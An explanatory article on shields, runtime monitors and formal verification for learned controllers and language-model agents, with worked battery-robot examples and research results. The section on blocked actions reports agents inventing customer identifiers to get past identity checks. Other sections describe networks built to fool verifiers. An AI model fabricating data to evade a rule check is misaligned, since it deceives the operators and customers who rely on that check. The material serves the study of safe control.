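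Suppose the robot's task B uses 4 or 5 units of charge. The set starts with the 80 states in which the charge *b* is at least 1. The robot can charge in all of them, and charging keeps it in the set, so step 2 removes no states. The shield permits task A when the robot has at least 4 units, permits tasks B and C when it has at least 6, and always permits charging. A robot that starts with a full battery and runs C has 5 units left. The policy then selects B, which might empty the battery, so the shield blocks B and permits only A or charging.

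The calculation also accounts for failures several steps ahead. Suppose driving to the charger uses 2 units and the robot must end its shift there. With 1 or 2 units, the robot can neither reach the charger nor do a task, so the first pass removes those states. The second pass removes no more, because a robot with at least 3 units can still reach the charger. The robot now needs at least 6 units to start task A and 8 to start B or C, so it can't finish B with 1 unit left and run out of power on the way to the charger. In the article's example of a drone in the wind, the program needs three passes, because the wind can force the drone into a building from up to three moves away.

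If the program removes the start state, no shield can guarantee safety from there, and the engineer has to relax the rule or change the system.

A shield's model can leave out anything that does not affect safety. The robot's limits depend only on its charge, so the shield can track just 11 charge levels and ignore which tasks are left. Könighofer and colleagues report that such reductions help shields handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may have far more.

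### Safety without progress

A robot that only charges never triggers the shield, so finishing the tasks is a separate requirement. A badly designed shield can even prevent the robot from finishing them. Suppose the shield replaces every blocked action with waiting, which uses no charge. With 5 units of charge and tasks A and B left, the policy selects B and the shield makes the robot wait. Waiting doesn't change the state, so the policy selects B again, and the robot waits forever.

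If the shield sends the robot to charge instead, the robot still finishes all three tasks within six steps. The earlier progress proof still applies because charging always brings the robot to at least 6 units, where the shield permits every task.

A shield can support a liveness property by keeping the system out of states from which it can't reach the goal, such as one where a drone has too little battery to reach its destination. Könighofer and colleagues note that guaranteeing the system reaches the goal requires a further assumption, for example that the learning program keeps trying random actions and so eventually gets there.

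### Lists, corrections and backup controllers

In *pre-shielding*, the shield gives the policy a list of safe actions and the policy picks the best one. In *post-shielding*, the policy picks first and the shield replaces an unsafe choice. At 5 units with A and B left, the robot's network scores B at 2, A at 1 and charging at 0. With pre-shielding, the robot runs A. A post-shield could use the network's ranking to choose A, or it could always substitute charging. Either way, the robot finishes its three tasks in four actions.

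The choice between pre-shielding and post-shielding matters more during training. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes pre-shielding easy. Post-shielding works with any algorithm but can slow exploration. It can also train the network incorrectly, because the reward results from the substitute action rather than the one the network chose. The training program should therefore credit the reward to the action that the robot carried out.

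*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows that algorithms that converge on ordinary Markov decision processes also converge with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another such process. If a post-shield chooses replacements for unsafe actions at random, the probabilities must stay the same throughout training for this result to hold.

Engineers can also pair the learned policy with a *backup controller*, a simple program that they have verified separately. In this arrangement, called a *Simplex architecture*, a monitor switches to the backup before the system leaves the region where the backup can keep it safe. The backup might brake a car, land a drone or send the robot to its charger. Engineers then only have to prove that the backup is safe, without working out every safe action in every state.

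A monitor that switches to a fixed backup is more cautious than a shield. Suppose a robot is 2 units from one charger and 1 unit from another, but the backup always drives to the farther one. The monitor has to switch while the robot still has 3 units of charge, although a shield could let the charge fall to 2 and send the robot to the nearer charger.

### Accepting some risk

Sometimes no action is completely safe. A *probabilistic shield* permits an action if, with the safest possible choices afterwards, the risk of a violation within the next *h* steps stays at or below a limit ε.

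This limit applies to each decision, so it can fail to limit the risk of the whole run. Suppose the limit is 10%, and at each of four steps a robot can take a shortcut that has a 10% risk of an accident. The shield permits each shortcut because the robot could avoid all the later ones. If the robot takes all four, its risk of an accident is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield could count the risks already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues say that this tends to be overcautious and hard to compute.

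*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) compares each action with the safest one available rather than with a fixed limit, so the safest action is always permitted, even when it is dangerous.

Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package between buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that wind would push it off course. They compared training without a shield to training with shields that had risk limits of 0%, 3% and 5% over 20 steps. Stricter limits led to fewer collisions. The drones with limits of 3% and 5% learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one with a limit of 0%, which took a long detour around the buildings.

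In another test, a second drone might try to cause a collision. The shielded drone never collided, even during training, and learned its task in a fraction of the time the unshielded drone took, though the unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward. These tests used small grid worlds and gave the shield a correct model, so they provide little evidence of how shields perform with inaccurate models. A later section covers monitors that test the model.

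### Scheduling hard and soft tasks

*Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) applies shielding to a processor shared by several tasks. Each task repeatedly releases jobs, and the scheduler picks one to run at each clock tick. It can interrupt a job and resume it later. Jobs from *hard* tasks must never miss their deadlines, while a missed deadline for a *soft* task adds a penalty.

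In one of their examples, a hard and a soft task each release a job every 3 ticks, due 2 ticks later. The hard job needs 1 tick. The soft job needs 1 tick with probability 0.4 and 2 ticks with probability 0.6, and missing its deadline incurs a penalty of 10. The scheduler may run either job first, but if it starts with the soft job, it must run the hard one next. Either way, the soft job gets only one tick before its deadline, so it is late with probability 0.6. The average penalty is 6 every 3 ticks, or 2 per tick. A scheduler that never runs the soft job is also safe, but its average penalty is about 3.3 per tick.

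The scheduler starts with the deadlines, the possible running times and the possible gaps between jobs, but it has to learn how likely each value is. The safe set depends only on which values are possible, so a program can compute the shield before learning starts. The scheduler then misses no hard deadlines while it learns the probabilities.

The learning guarantee is *probably approximately correct*: with probability at least 1 − γ, every learned probability is within ε of its true value. For a quantity with r possible values, each with a probability above ε, it is enough to observe

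r × ⌈(ln 2r − ln γ) / (2ε²)⌉

independent samples, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a job that takes either 1 or 2 ticks, 1,754 samples are enough for an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence.

The scheduler learns a job's running time only if the job finishes, which hard jobs always do but soft jobs may not. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues therefore require that, for each soft task, the scheduler can reach a point where it can guarantee finishing a new job without endangering a hard deadline. For example, suppose a hard job arrives every 4 ticks and must run for the first 2, while a soft job arrives every 3 ticks, needs 1 or 2 ticks and is due after 2. Only every fourth soft job arrives when the next two ticks are free, but those jobs are enough for the scheduler to learn from. A stricter condition, which this example fails, also guarantees that the total learning time grows only polynomially.

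The researchers also prove that an optimal schedule for a sufficiently accurate learned model is close to optimal in reality. For a model with 10,000 decision states and a smallest probability of 0.1, guaranteeing a cost within 0.1 of the optimum requires errors no larger than about one in eight million, which takes more than 100 trillion samples per learned quantity. In the experiments, learning stopped long before that point, so the reported near-optimal costs were measured but not proven. The safety guarantee does not depend on the number of samples.

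### How well the safe schedulers performed

For large systems, the researchers used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates possible futures before each decision. They compared it with deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the long-term cost of each action. Both methods ran with one of two safety filters. The *most general safe scheduler* permits every safe choice, like the shields above. *Earliest deadline first* always runs the hard job with the nearest deadline and permits soft jobs only when no hard job is waiting. This rule is provably safe whenever the hard tasks can all meet their deadlines, and it doesn't require computing a safe set.

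The table shows the average penalty for missed soft deadlines over 600 steps. In the last column, the network received a large penalty for missing hard deadlines but had no filter.

| Hard and soft tasks | States | Search, all safe choices | Search, earliest deadline | Q-learning, all safe choices | Q-learning, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10⁴ | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
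| 1 and 3 | 10⁵ | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 | Missed a hard deadline |
| 2 and 5 | 10¹⁰ | 1.93 | 2.14 | 2.39 | Missed a hard deadline |
| 4 and 12 | 10³⁰ | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.68 | Missed a hard deadline |

Q-learning with large penalties but no filter missed hard deadlines in six of the eight systems that had hard tasks, so penalties could not replace a filter. On the larger systems, the earliest-deadline rule performed only slightly worse than permitting every safe choice, so it is a practical option when the full safe set is too large to compute.

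The optimal costs were 0.07 for the first row and 0.28 for the second, well below those of the best safe methods. The model checker Storm could calculate these optimal costs only for small systems. Tree search also took one to four minutes per decision on a laptop, far too long for a real processor. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues expect better code and parallel computing to speed it up substantially.

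### Running the shield only where it is needed

The robot's shield is a small table, so looking up an action takes almost no time. With continuous inputs such as distances and angles, a shield may have to evaluate many formulas at every step. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this overhead in two navigation tasks.

Researchers trained more than 250 networks for each task and picked the best five. In Particle World, where an agent moves through a two-dimensional space with obstacles, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. In a further test without a shield, collision rates were 0.21% to 0.62%, which 100 trials can easily miss. A full shield prevented every collision. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but checking all of them made the computation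 take 31 to 40 times as long.

Verification can show where the shield is unnecessary. The method divides the input space into regions and uses sampling to estimate which ones are safe. The verifier Marabou then tries to prove that each region estimated to be safe is safe, and reclassifies any in which it finds a counterexample. In Particle World, this left about 60,000 unsafe regions, too many to search quickly at every step, so the method merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions include some safe inputs, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

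| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time with a full shield | 31 to 40 times the unshielded time | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Computing time with the guided shield | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Share of decisions with the guided shield active | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |
| Basis for switching the shield off | Proof | Sampling |

The results are better for Mapless Navigation, in which a robot finds its way with local sensors, but the guarantee is weaker. Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proofs there to save time, so the shield may be off in a region that still contains an unsafe input. In Particle World, the proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network on a computing cluster, but they were needed only once, before deployment.

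Whether the remaining delay matters depends on how often the system must make decisions. If a decision takes 1 millisecond without a shield, it might take 40 with a full shield and about 15 with the guided shield. Either shield is fast enough for ten decisions per second, but not for 100.

### Runtime checks on language-model agents

An agent built on a language model, which might handle bookings, orders or household chores, usually has no complete model of its environment from which to compute a safe set. Most runtime checks therefore test each *tool call* (a request to run a program, such as one that cancels an order) against written rules. The review by Dantas and colleagues describes AgentSpec, whose rules can block an action within milliseconds. In tests, it prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by agents that control a physical or simulated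 body, but a wrongly translated rule will still block the wrong actions.

Formalizing the policies as rules took only a few hours for each of three benchmarks in *Soteria* (2026), which combines verified planning with runtime checks. Most of that time was spent reading the policies and checking the generated rules.

A rule that checks one call at a time can miss harm caused by a sequence of calls. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but not to email that file to an outsider. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checks whole sequences of recorded calls against temporal formulas. The recordings include 36,700 runs from one benchmark and 483 attacks from another. Such checks need reliable records of where each piece of information came from, which existing benchmarks do not always supply. Recordings also cannot show what an agent would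 have done if a call had been blocked.

*ProbGuard* (2025) is designed to intervene before an agent breaks a rule. It learns a Markov chain from the agent's earlier runs and estimates the probability that the current run will end in a violation. According to Dantas and colleagues, it reduced household agents' unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, while the agents completed 80.4% of their tasks. About a third of the unsafe behaviour remained, so ProbGuard does not offer a guarantee like a shield's. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, without false alarms.

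### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents can still finish their work when a checker blocks unsafe actions. The researchers ran 2,970 conversations, with and without checks, using two fairly small language models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The rules require, for example, that the agent verify a customer's identity before changing an order.

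The checks intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without any violation. After a block, the larger of the two models succeeded in 21% of cases in the simpler tasks and almost none in the complex shop tasks. The checks also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

These results are limited evidence about formal enforcement. The checker was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, so it could misjudge an action. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway. The paper also describes the 94% both as a share of rule-breaking actions and as a share of conversations with an intercepted action, which can be very different quantities. Small models may complete few tasks safely even without blocking, so the low success rate alone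 does not measure the harm done by blocking.

In many of the violations, agents invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. Dantas and colleagues describe agents stuck in a loop of blocked attempts. Sah and colleagues also report that in many tasks agents reached the right result by breaking the rules, so the invented identifiers often worked.

The reviewers rate the evidence for this trade-off "Very Low", the lowest grade. It comes from one study of one narrow kind of task, and the main figures have no confidence intervals. The reviewers give the same grade to the evidence on *ProbGuard*'s early warnings, which comes from one study in two domains, and to the evidence that runtime checks achieve full compliance in restricted settings. Two other benchmarks show similar gaps between completing tasks and completing them safely, but an agent designed for safety narrowed the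 gap considerably on one of them.

The reviewers suggest that a blocked agent may perform badly because its training contained few examples of what to do after a refusal, though no study in the review tests this. If they are right, offering a safe alternative should work better than a bare refusal. Agent-C, another system in the review, offers one by steering the language model towards a permitted tool call while the model is still writing the call. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

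Even simple blocking can help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses short Python tests that compare a tool call with the contents of the database. These tests raised both task success and safety because they blocked data changes that the agent could not have recovered from. A similar test could look up customer identifiers and reject invented ones. Dantas and colleagues did not find this check in any system they reviewed.

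## Where the proved model and the running system differ

The robot's policy is proved safe when the robot starts with a full battery and task B uses 4 units. On a cold day, B uses 5 units and empties the battery. A shield that allows for B using 4 or 5 units prevents this failure, but the battery can still go flat if B uses 6, because the shield permits B whenever the robot has at least 6 units. For example, a robot that starts with 6 units and all three tasks to do runs C, charges from 1 unit back to 6, and then empties the battery by running B.

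The environment model is only one premise of the guarantee. The others can fail too:

| Premise | How it can fail on the robot | What can reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The start condition holds | Someone restarts the robot at 5 units with C outstanding | Reading the battery before each run |
| The specification expresses the harm | "Above 0" ignores the drive to the charger | Example plans and past accidents |
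| The environment model is right | Task B uses 5 units | Comparing each change in charge with the model |
| The software matches the model | The command "run B" arrives twice | Testing the code around the proved part |
| The verifier is correct | A rounding error leads to a false "safe" | A certificate that another program checks |
| The inputs are true | The battery gauge reads one unit too high | A second, independent sensor |

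### The deadlock in NASA's Remote Agent

The program Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 during a trial in May 1999. It used automated reasoning rather than a trained network. One component wrote plans, another (the executive) carried them out by running several tasks at once, and a third diagnosed failures.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues checked part of the executive with the model checker SPIN in 1997, while NASA was still developing the program. They focused on its core services, particularly a table in which tasks lock the conditions they depend on, so that one task cannot turn off a camera that another is using. Reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model took 12 person-weeks. SPIN then took at most 20 seconds per model and found five errors, four of which were caused by unexpected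 timing between tasks.

One error was in a background task that checks the table after every change. The task works in a loop:

1. Check the table and repair any inconsistency.
2. Test whether anything has changed since the last check.
3. If not, sleep until the next change.

If a change occurs between steps 2 and 3, the task has already decided to sleep and misses it. The researchers suggested making the two steps indivisible, so that no change can occur between them.

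Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. The next morning, after Remote Agent had achieved 70% of its objectives, its executive stopped responding because two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same gap between testing for a change and going to sleep, but in a different part of the executive.

The deadlock was in a part of Remote Agent that programmers wrote after the 1997 study ended. The study was meant to evaluate model checking, not to approve Remote Agent for flight, and the team lacked the resources to check everything. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not triggered the deadlock, which required very unlikely timing.

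The researchers never checked the faulty code with SPIN, so the flight did not refute a proof. Even for the code they did check, the result was weaker than a proof about the program, because they simplified the code by hand without showing that the model preserved every error.

After the flight, the researchers tested whether model checking could have found the fault. They received the source code but not the location of the error. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and another modelled them and found the deadlock within a weekend. Their memory of the 1997 error helped them narrow the search. When a model checker finds an error, engineers can search the rest of the program for the same pattern, but they have to repeat the search as others add code.

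The spacecraft's operators diagnosed the fault by that afternoon. They had a correction ready but did not send it, because they had not tested it enough and considered a second deadlock very unlikely. Remote Agent achieved its remaining objectives in a six-hour run that Friday.

### Bugs around verified code

Proved software also has to exchange data with software that nobody has proved. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs that let several servers act as one. Each came with a proof that a computer had checked. The researchers found 16 bugs:

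| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server deletes its old backup before it has saved the new one, so a crash in between loses data |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, a tool accepts incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | A test checks a condition that is always true at that point |
| Proved communication protocols | 0 | |

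Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make servers crash or hang. Several came from false assumptions about the network. One program relied on each message arriving exactly once but used a type of connection that can lose or duplicate messages. The same mistake would be dangerous for the robot. If the command "run B" arrives twice and the robot executes it both times, it uses 8 units instead of 4, although the policy chose the action only once.

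Another crash occurred in code that a tool had generated from the proved part. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of memory for nested function calls. The proof covered what this code returns but not how much memory it needs.

The study covers only three research prototypes, so its results are weak evidence about verified software in general. But the researchers spent more than eight months on it, looked specifically for protocol errors and found none. Mature unverified systems have many such errors, so this is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. The program with the least unverified code also had no bugs in its connecting code.

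Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the connecting code separately. Their test programs duplicate and reorder messages, interrupt disk operations and simulate errors from the operating system. These programs, together with tests of the specifications and tools, detect 13 of the 16 bugs. For a learned scheduler, this means testing the code that reads the sensors, converts the readings into the network's inputs and sends out the chosen action.

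### Rounding errors in neural networks

Most verifiers treat a neural network as a function of real numbers, but computers calculate with *floating-point numbers*, which keep a limited number of digits. The result can therefore depend on the order of the calculation. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, so 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 gives 0, while 1,000 − 1,000 + 4 gives 4.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for cases in which floating-point rounding errors contradict a verifier's result. They tested image classifiers with a verifier meant to prove that small changes to an image could not alter its label. They used 64 images and five ways of computing the network, which gave 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found a slightly changed image that received a different label, although the verifier had ruled this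 out. The fastest way of computing the network, which also had larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The researchers adjusted the images until the verifier's claim only just held, so 82 in 320 is not an error rate for normal use. However, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports violations for unaltered test images.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that a verifier can avoid mistakes in its own arithmetic and still prove a result about the wrong computation. Many verifiers correctly bound the output that the network would have with unlimited precision, but the deployed network computes a slightly different output, which can vary with the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs processed at once.

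Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed at least two of the planted faults. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, but a company that relies on a verifier to vet networks from outsiders could accept one.

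Rounding can change a policy's decision when two actions have almost the same score. Suppose every computed score is within E of its exact value. If a verifier proves that the best action leads by more than 2E, rounding cannot change the decision. An engineer can add this margin to the property, but must know a valid E for the computer that runs the policy. The proof also fails wherever two actions are nearly tied.

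Jia and Rinard discuss several other remedies:

- **Exact arithmetic.** The verifier can calculate with fractions, but this is likely to be slow, and the result applies only if the deployed network uses exact arithmetic too.
- **Cautious rounding.** The verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The bounds then have to match the way the deployed network is computed, so a faster library can invalidate them.
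- **Coarser numbers.** Suppose all values passed between neurons are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computing error is at most E and s₀s₁ > 2E, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum.

The robot's network already meets the last condition, because its inputs and weights are small whole numbers that a computer adds and multiplies exactly. Using lower-precision numbers in a large network may reduce its accuracy, and the engineer has to verify the lower-precision network rather than the original.

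Szász and colleagues expect verifiers that are sound for deployed networks to need strong assumptions about the computing environment. A verifier can follow the order of operations exactly if it is fixed and known, but if the order varies from run to run, the verifier has to cover every possible order, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is an attempt to certify networks as they run in floating-point arithmetic.

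Checking a policy state by state largely avoids the problem, because the checking program queries the deployed network in every reachable state and records the actions the network actually chooses, including any effects of rounding. The queries must use the same hardware, library and settings as the robot, and the network must always give the same output for the same input.

### Certificates for network verifiers

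The networks by Szász and colleagues can expose unsound verifiers, as can the hidden counterexamples in the verification competition. Jia and Rinard mention earlier benchmarks on which two well-known verifiers, Reluplex and MIPVerify, occasionally gave wrong results. A verifier can pass every benchmark and still give wrong results on other networks.

Certificates like Marabou's let users check individual verdicts. Suppose a verifier has to show that the robot never empties its battery by running task C from 6 units or more. A violation would require b ≥ 6, b′ = b − 5 and b′ ≤ 0, where b is the charge before the task and b′ is the charge afterwards. The first two conditions imply b′ ≥ 1, which contradicts the third. A checker only has to multiply the constraints by the numbers in the certificate and add the results, so it can be a program short enough for its developers to prove correct.

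The checker needs exact fractions. If a proof multiplies a constraint containing 3b by 1/3 to cancel b, but the certificate gives the multiplier as 0.333, 0.001b remains and the contradiction may disappear. A checker that ignores such remainders could accept a false proof.

Engineers can also verify the whole program instead of each answer. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* cites one such program, a formally verified certifier that shows small input changes do not alter a network's decision.

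Neither approach removes the difference between the exact network and the deployed one. Even with a correct certificate, one of the networks by Szász and colleagues would still misbehave on some computers.

### Proofs after retraining

A proof about a policy applies to only one set of weights. Suppose retraining changes the constant in the robot's first neuron from 5 to 4, so that the robot charges only below 4 units. The robot is still safe if it starts with a full battery, as its charge goes from 10 to 5, 1, 6 and then 3. But if it starts with 9 units, task C leaves it with 4, and the battery goes flat when it runs B. The old policy was safe from 9 units because the robot would have charged before running B. A quick test from a full battery would not reveal this difference.

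Compressing the network or rounding its weights to save memory changes the policy. Switching to a new software library doesn't change the weights, but it can change how the network's calculations are rounded.

After retraining a policy, the operator has to repeat the proof. In the experiments by Vinzent and colleagues, verifying the largest network for the sliding-tile puzzle took almost 12 hours, which is acceptable if the policy is retrained every month but not every hour. Predicate abstraction is sound with any list of predicates, so the verifier can start from those that worked for the old policy. An old invariant may still hold, and testing it takes less work than finding a new one. The 2026 paper on floating-point certification also cites a method for transferring proofs between approximate versions of the same network.

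To prevent an unverified network from running by mistake, the operator can store a *cryptographic hash* of the verified file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The control software recomputes the hash at start-up and loads the network only if the two hashes match.

Plan validators and shields do not have this problem, so they suit a policy that keeps learning during operation.

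### Allowing for a wider range of behaviour

An engineer who is unsure how much charge task B uses can put a range into the model instead of a single value. The proof then covers every value in the range, but the policy has to be more cautious. Suppose the robot charges whenever its battery is below a single threshold, which the engineer sets one unit above the most charge any task might use. The table shows the effect of this caution on an ordinary day, when B uses 4 units and the robot starts with a full battery.

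| Most that B may use in the model | Robot charges below | Charges needed to finish the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | No threshold is safe | The robot can never start B |

Allowing for B to use 5 units adds no charge on that day, but allowing for 6 adds one every day, even if B never uses that much. If the model allows for 10, the only safe policy is to skip B. A wide range can therefore make a system useless without making the proof harder.

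If the engineer knows roughly how often B uses 5 units, the model can use a probability interval. To find the worst case in each state, the model checker gives every outcome its minimum probability, then assigns the rest to the most dangerous outcomes first, up to each one's maximum.

Suppose an action has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Permitted probability | Risk of a later violation | Worst-case probability |
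|---|---|---|---|
| Flat battery | 0 to 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Low battery | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| High battery | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

The minimum probabilities add up to 0.6. Of the remaining 0.4, the model checker assigns 0.1 to the flat battery and 0.3 to the low one. The worst-case risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25.

Small uncertainties grow over long runs. If B uses 5 units with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, the robot's risk on one day is between 5% and 20%. Over a week of daily runs that each start from a full battery, it is between 30% and 79%.

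More data narrows the interval. If B used 5 units in 10 of 100 recorded runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval from 0 to about 0.24. With 1,000 of 10,000 runs, the interval is about 0.09 to 0.11. The safety result then holds with only 95% confidence. It also assumes that future days resemble the recorded ones, so runs recorded only in summer are weak evidence about January.

Interval models can also be too pessimistic. If task A uses more charge in hot weather and B uses more in cold weather, the worst case may assume high use by both on the same day. To prevent this, the modeller has to add the weather to the state, which increases the number of states. Intervals also don't account for outcomes missing from the model. If B can use 6 units but the model lists only 4 and 5, the calculated risk excludes the 6-unit case.

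### Monitors that compare the world with the model

Instead of widening the model in advance, engineers can check during operation whether it still fits. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, do this with ModelPlex, a method that turns a verified model into conditions that a computer can test at every step. ModelPlex also produces a proof that the conditions match the model. There are two types of monitor:

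- A *controller monitor* tests whether the model permits an action in the current state, much as a shield does.
- A *model monitor* tests whether the state after the action is one that the model could have produced.

Suppose a car has position p and speed v and accelerates at a constant rate A for t seconds. In the model, its new speed is v + At and its new position is p + vt + At²/2. A car that starts at 10 metres per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared should therefore be moving at 12 metres per second after one second and be 11 metres further along. If the sensors measure a speed of 11 metres per second instead, the model monitor signals a violation.

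For the robot, the model monitor tests whether running B lowers the charge by exactly 4 units. If the battery gauge is accurate only to within one unit, this test causes false alarms. Accepting any drop from 3 to 5 units prevents most of them, but then the monitor no longer detects the effect of a cold day. The engineer has to choose between false alarms and missed deviations, or buy a better gauge.

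Fulton and Platzer combine the two monitors with reinforcement learning. As long as the model monitor detects no violation, the learning program may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. They prove that the system then stays safe throughout training with any learning algorithm, provided that the environment behaves as the model describes.

The method was tested in a simple simulation of one car following another. After 100,000 training steps, each learned policy ran from 12,848 starting states. In half of the tests, the environment violated the model by suddenly changing the distance between the cars by 2 units with a probability of 5%.

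| Environment | Monitors | Crashed | Lost the leading car | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | Yes | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | No | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With sudden changes | Yes | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With sudden changes | No | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The first row is consistent with the theorem, but the policy followed the leading car steadily from less than 4% of the starting states. The five crashes in the third row show that the theorem no longer applies once the model is wrong. The comparison with ordinary training probably overstates the benefit of the monitors, because the researchers used a very basic learning algorithm with which the car crashed from more than 80% of the starting states.

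### What a monitor can promise after an alarm

A model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. When the robot starts with a full battery on a cold day, the charge is already 0 by the time the monitor detects that B used 5 units. If the robot starts with 9 units, task C leaves 4, the robot charges to 9, and B leaves 4. The monitor then raises the alarm while the robot can still recharge.

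Engineers can keep a reserve so that the robot survives the first deviation from the model. Suppose the model allows B to use up to 5 units, and the robot starts B only with at least 8. According to the model, at least 3 units remain afterwards. If B unexpectedly uses 6 or 7, the robot still has at least 1 or 2 left, and the monitor can stop it from starting another task. The reserve does not help if B uses 8. It also makes the robot charge more often, even when B stays within 5 units.

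After an alarm, the original proof no longer shows which actions are safe. Fulton and Platzer's program may then choose any action, because the list of permitted actions comes from the model that has just failed. One version of the program rewards the car for returning to a situation the model describes. Under the strongest disturbances they tested, this version crashed from 34 starting states, compared with 41 for the standard version. These are single counts, so the difference could be due to chance.

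A fallback plan can have its own guarantee if it depends on fewer assumptions. Sending the robot to charge requires a working charger that the robot can reach, but it doesn't require knowing how much charge task B uses. If the alarm went off because someone unplugged the charger, this fallback fails too. Engineers therefore have to check whether one event could invalidate both the main model and the fallback's assumptions.

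### Errors in sensors and camera images

Fulton and Platzer assume that the learning program can observe the entire state directly. In practice, a policy receives only sensor readings. Suppose the robot's battery gauge reads one unit too high. The robot starts with 9 units, runs C and has 4 left. The gauge shows 5, so the policy runs B instead of charging, and the battery goes flat.

A model monitor would not detect this error, because a constant error cancels out when the monitor compares two readings. The readings fall from 10 to 5 and then to 1, exactly as the model predicts. Other checks could reveal the error, since a full battery would read 11, which is impossible, and a second sensor that works on a different principle would give a different reading.

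If an engineer knows that the error is at most one unit, the proof can account for it. A reading of r then stands for any charge from r − 1 to r + 1, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe for every charge in that range. Task C would require a reading of 7 instead of 6.

Camera images are harder because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels look like a runway. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a wing-mounted camera, each processed to 128 pixels. They trained a second network, a *generator*, to produce runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values for other variation, such as which part of the dashed centre line is visible.

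Connecting the generator's output to the steering network's input produces a combined network with four inputs instead of 128, few enough for existing verification methods to handle. The researchers divided the aircraft's positions and headings into small cells and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The training images came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway. If a real camera captures something different, such as fresh skid marks or unusual light, the steering network may respond in a way that the proof does not cover.

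To measure this gap, Katz and colleagues calculate the distance from each training image to the closest image that the generator can produce. Small distances show that the generator covers the training data well, but not that it covers conditions missing from that data. One of the simplified generators they trained produced too little variety. Such a generator can make verification easier because there are fewer images to check, but it also weakens the guarantee.

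### Inputs distorted by users and attackers

Some wrong inputs are deliberate. Suppose the robot's shield takes each task's energy use from a form, and a user enters 3 units instead of 5 for task C to get it done immediately. The shield then permits C with only 4 units left in the battery, which goes flat during the task. The shield's proof is correct for the number the user entered. The proofs for the Decima scheduler leave a similar gap, because they cover only users who overstate their numbers.

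The operator can prevent this by using the highest measured value for each task and ignoring lower entries. Tasks that do use less charge then wait longer than necessary. A monitor can also compare the entry with the charge actually used, but it detects a false entry only after the robot has run the task.

Attackers can also manipulate a policy's inputs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists vulnerability to such manipulation among the well-known weaknesses of learned robot policies, along with poor performance in situations unlike those in training. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work that found sequences of small image disturbances that could steer the taxiing aircraft off the runway.

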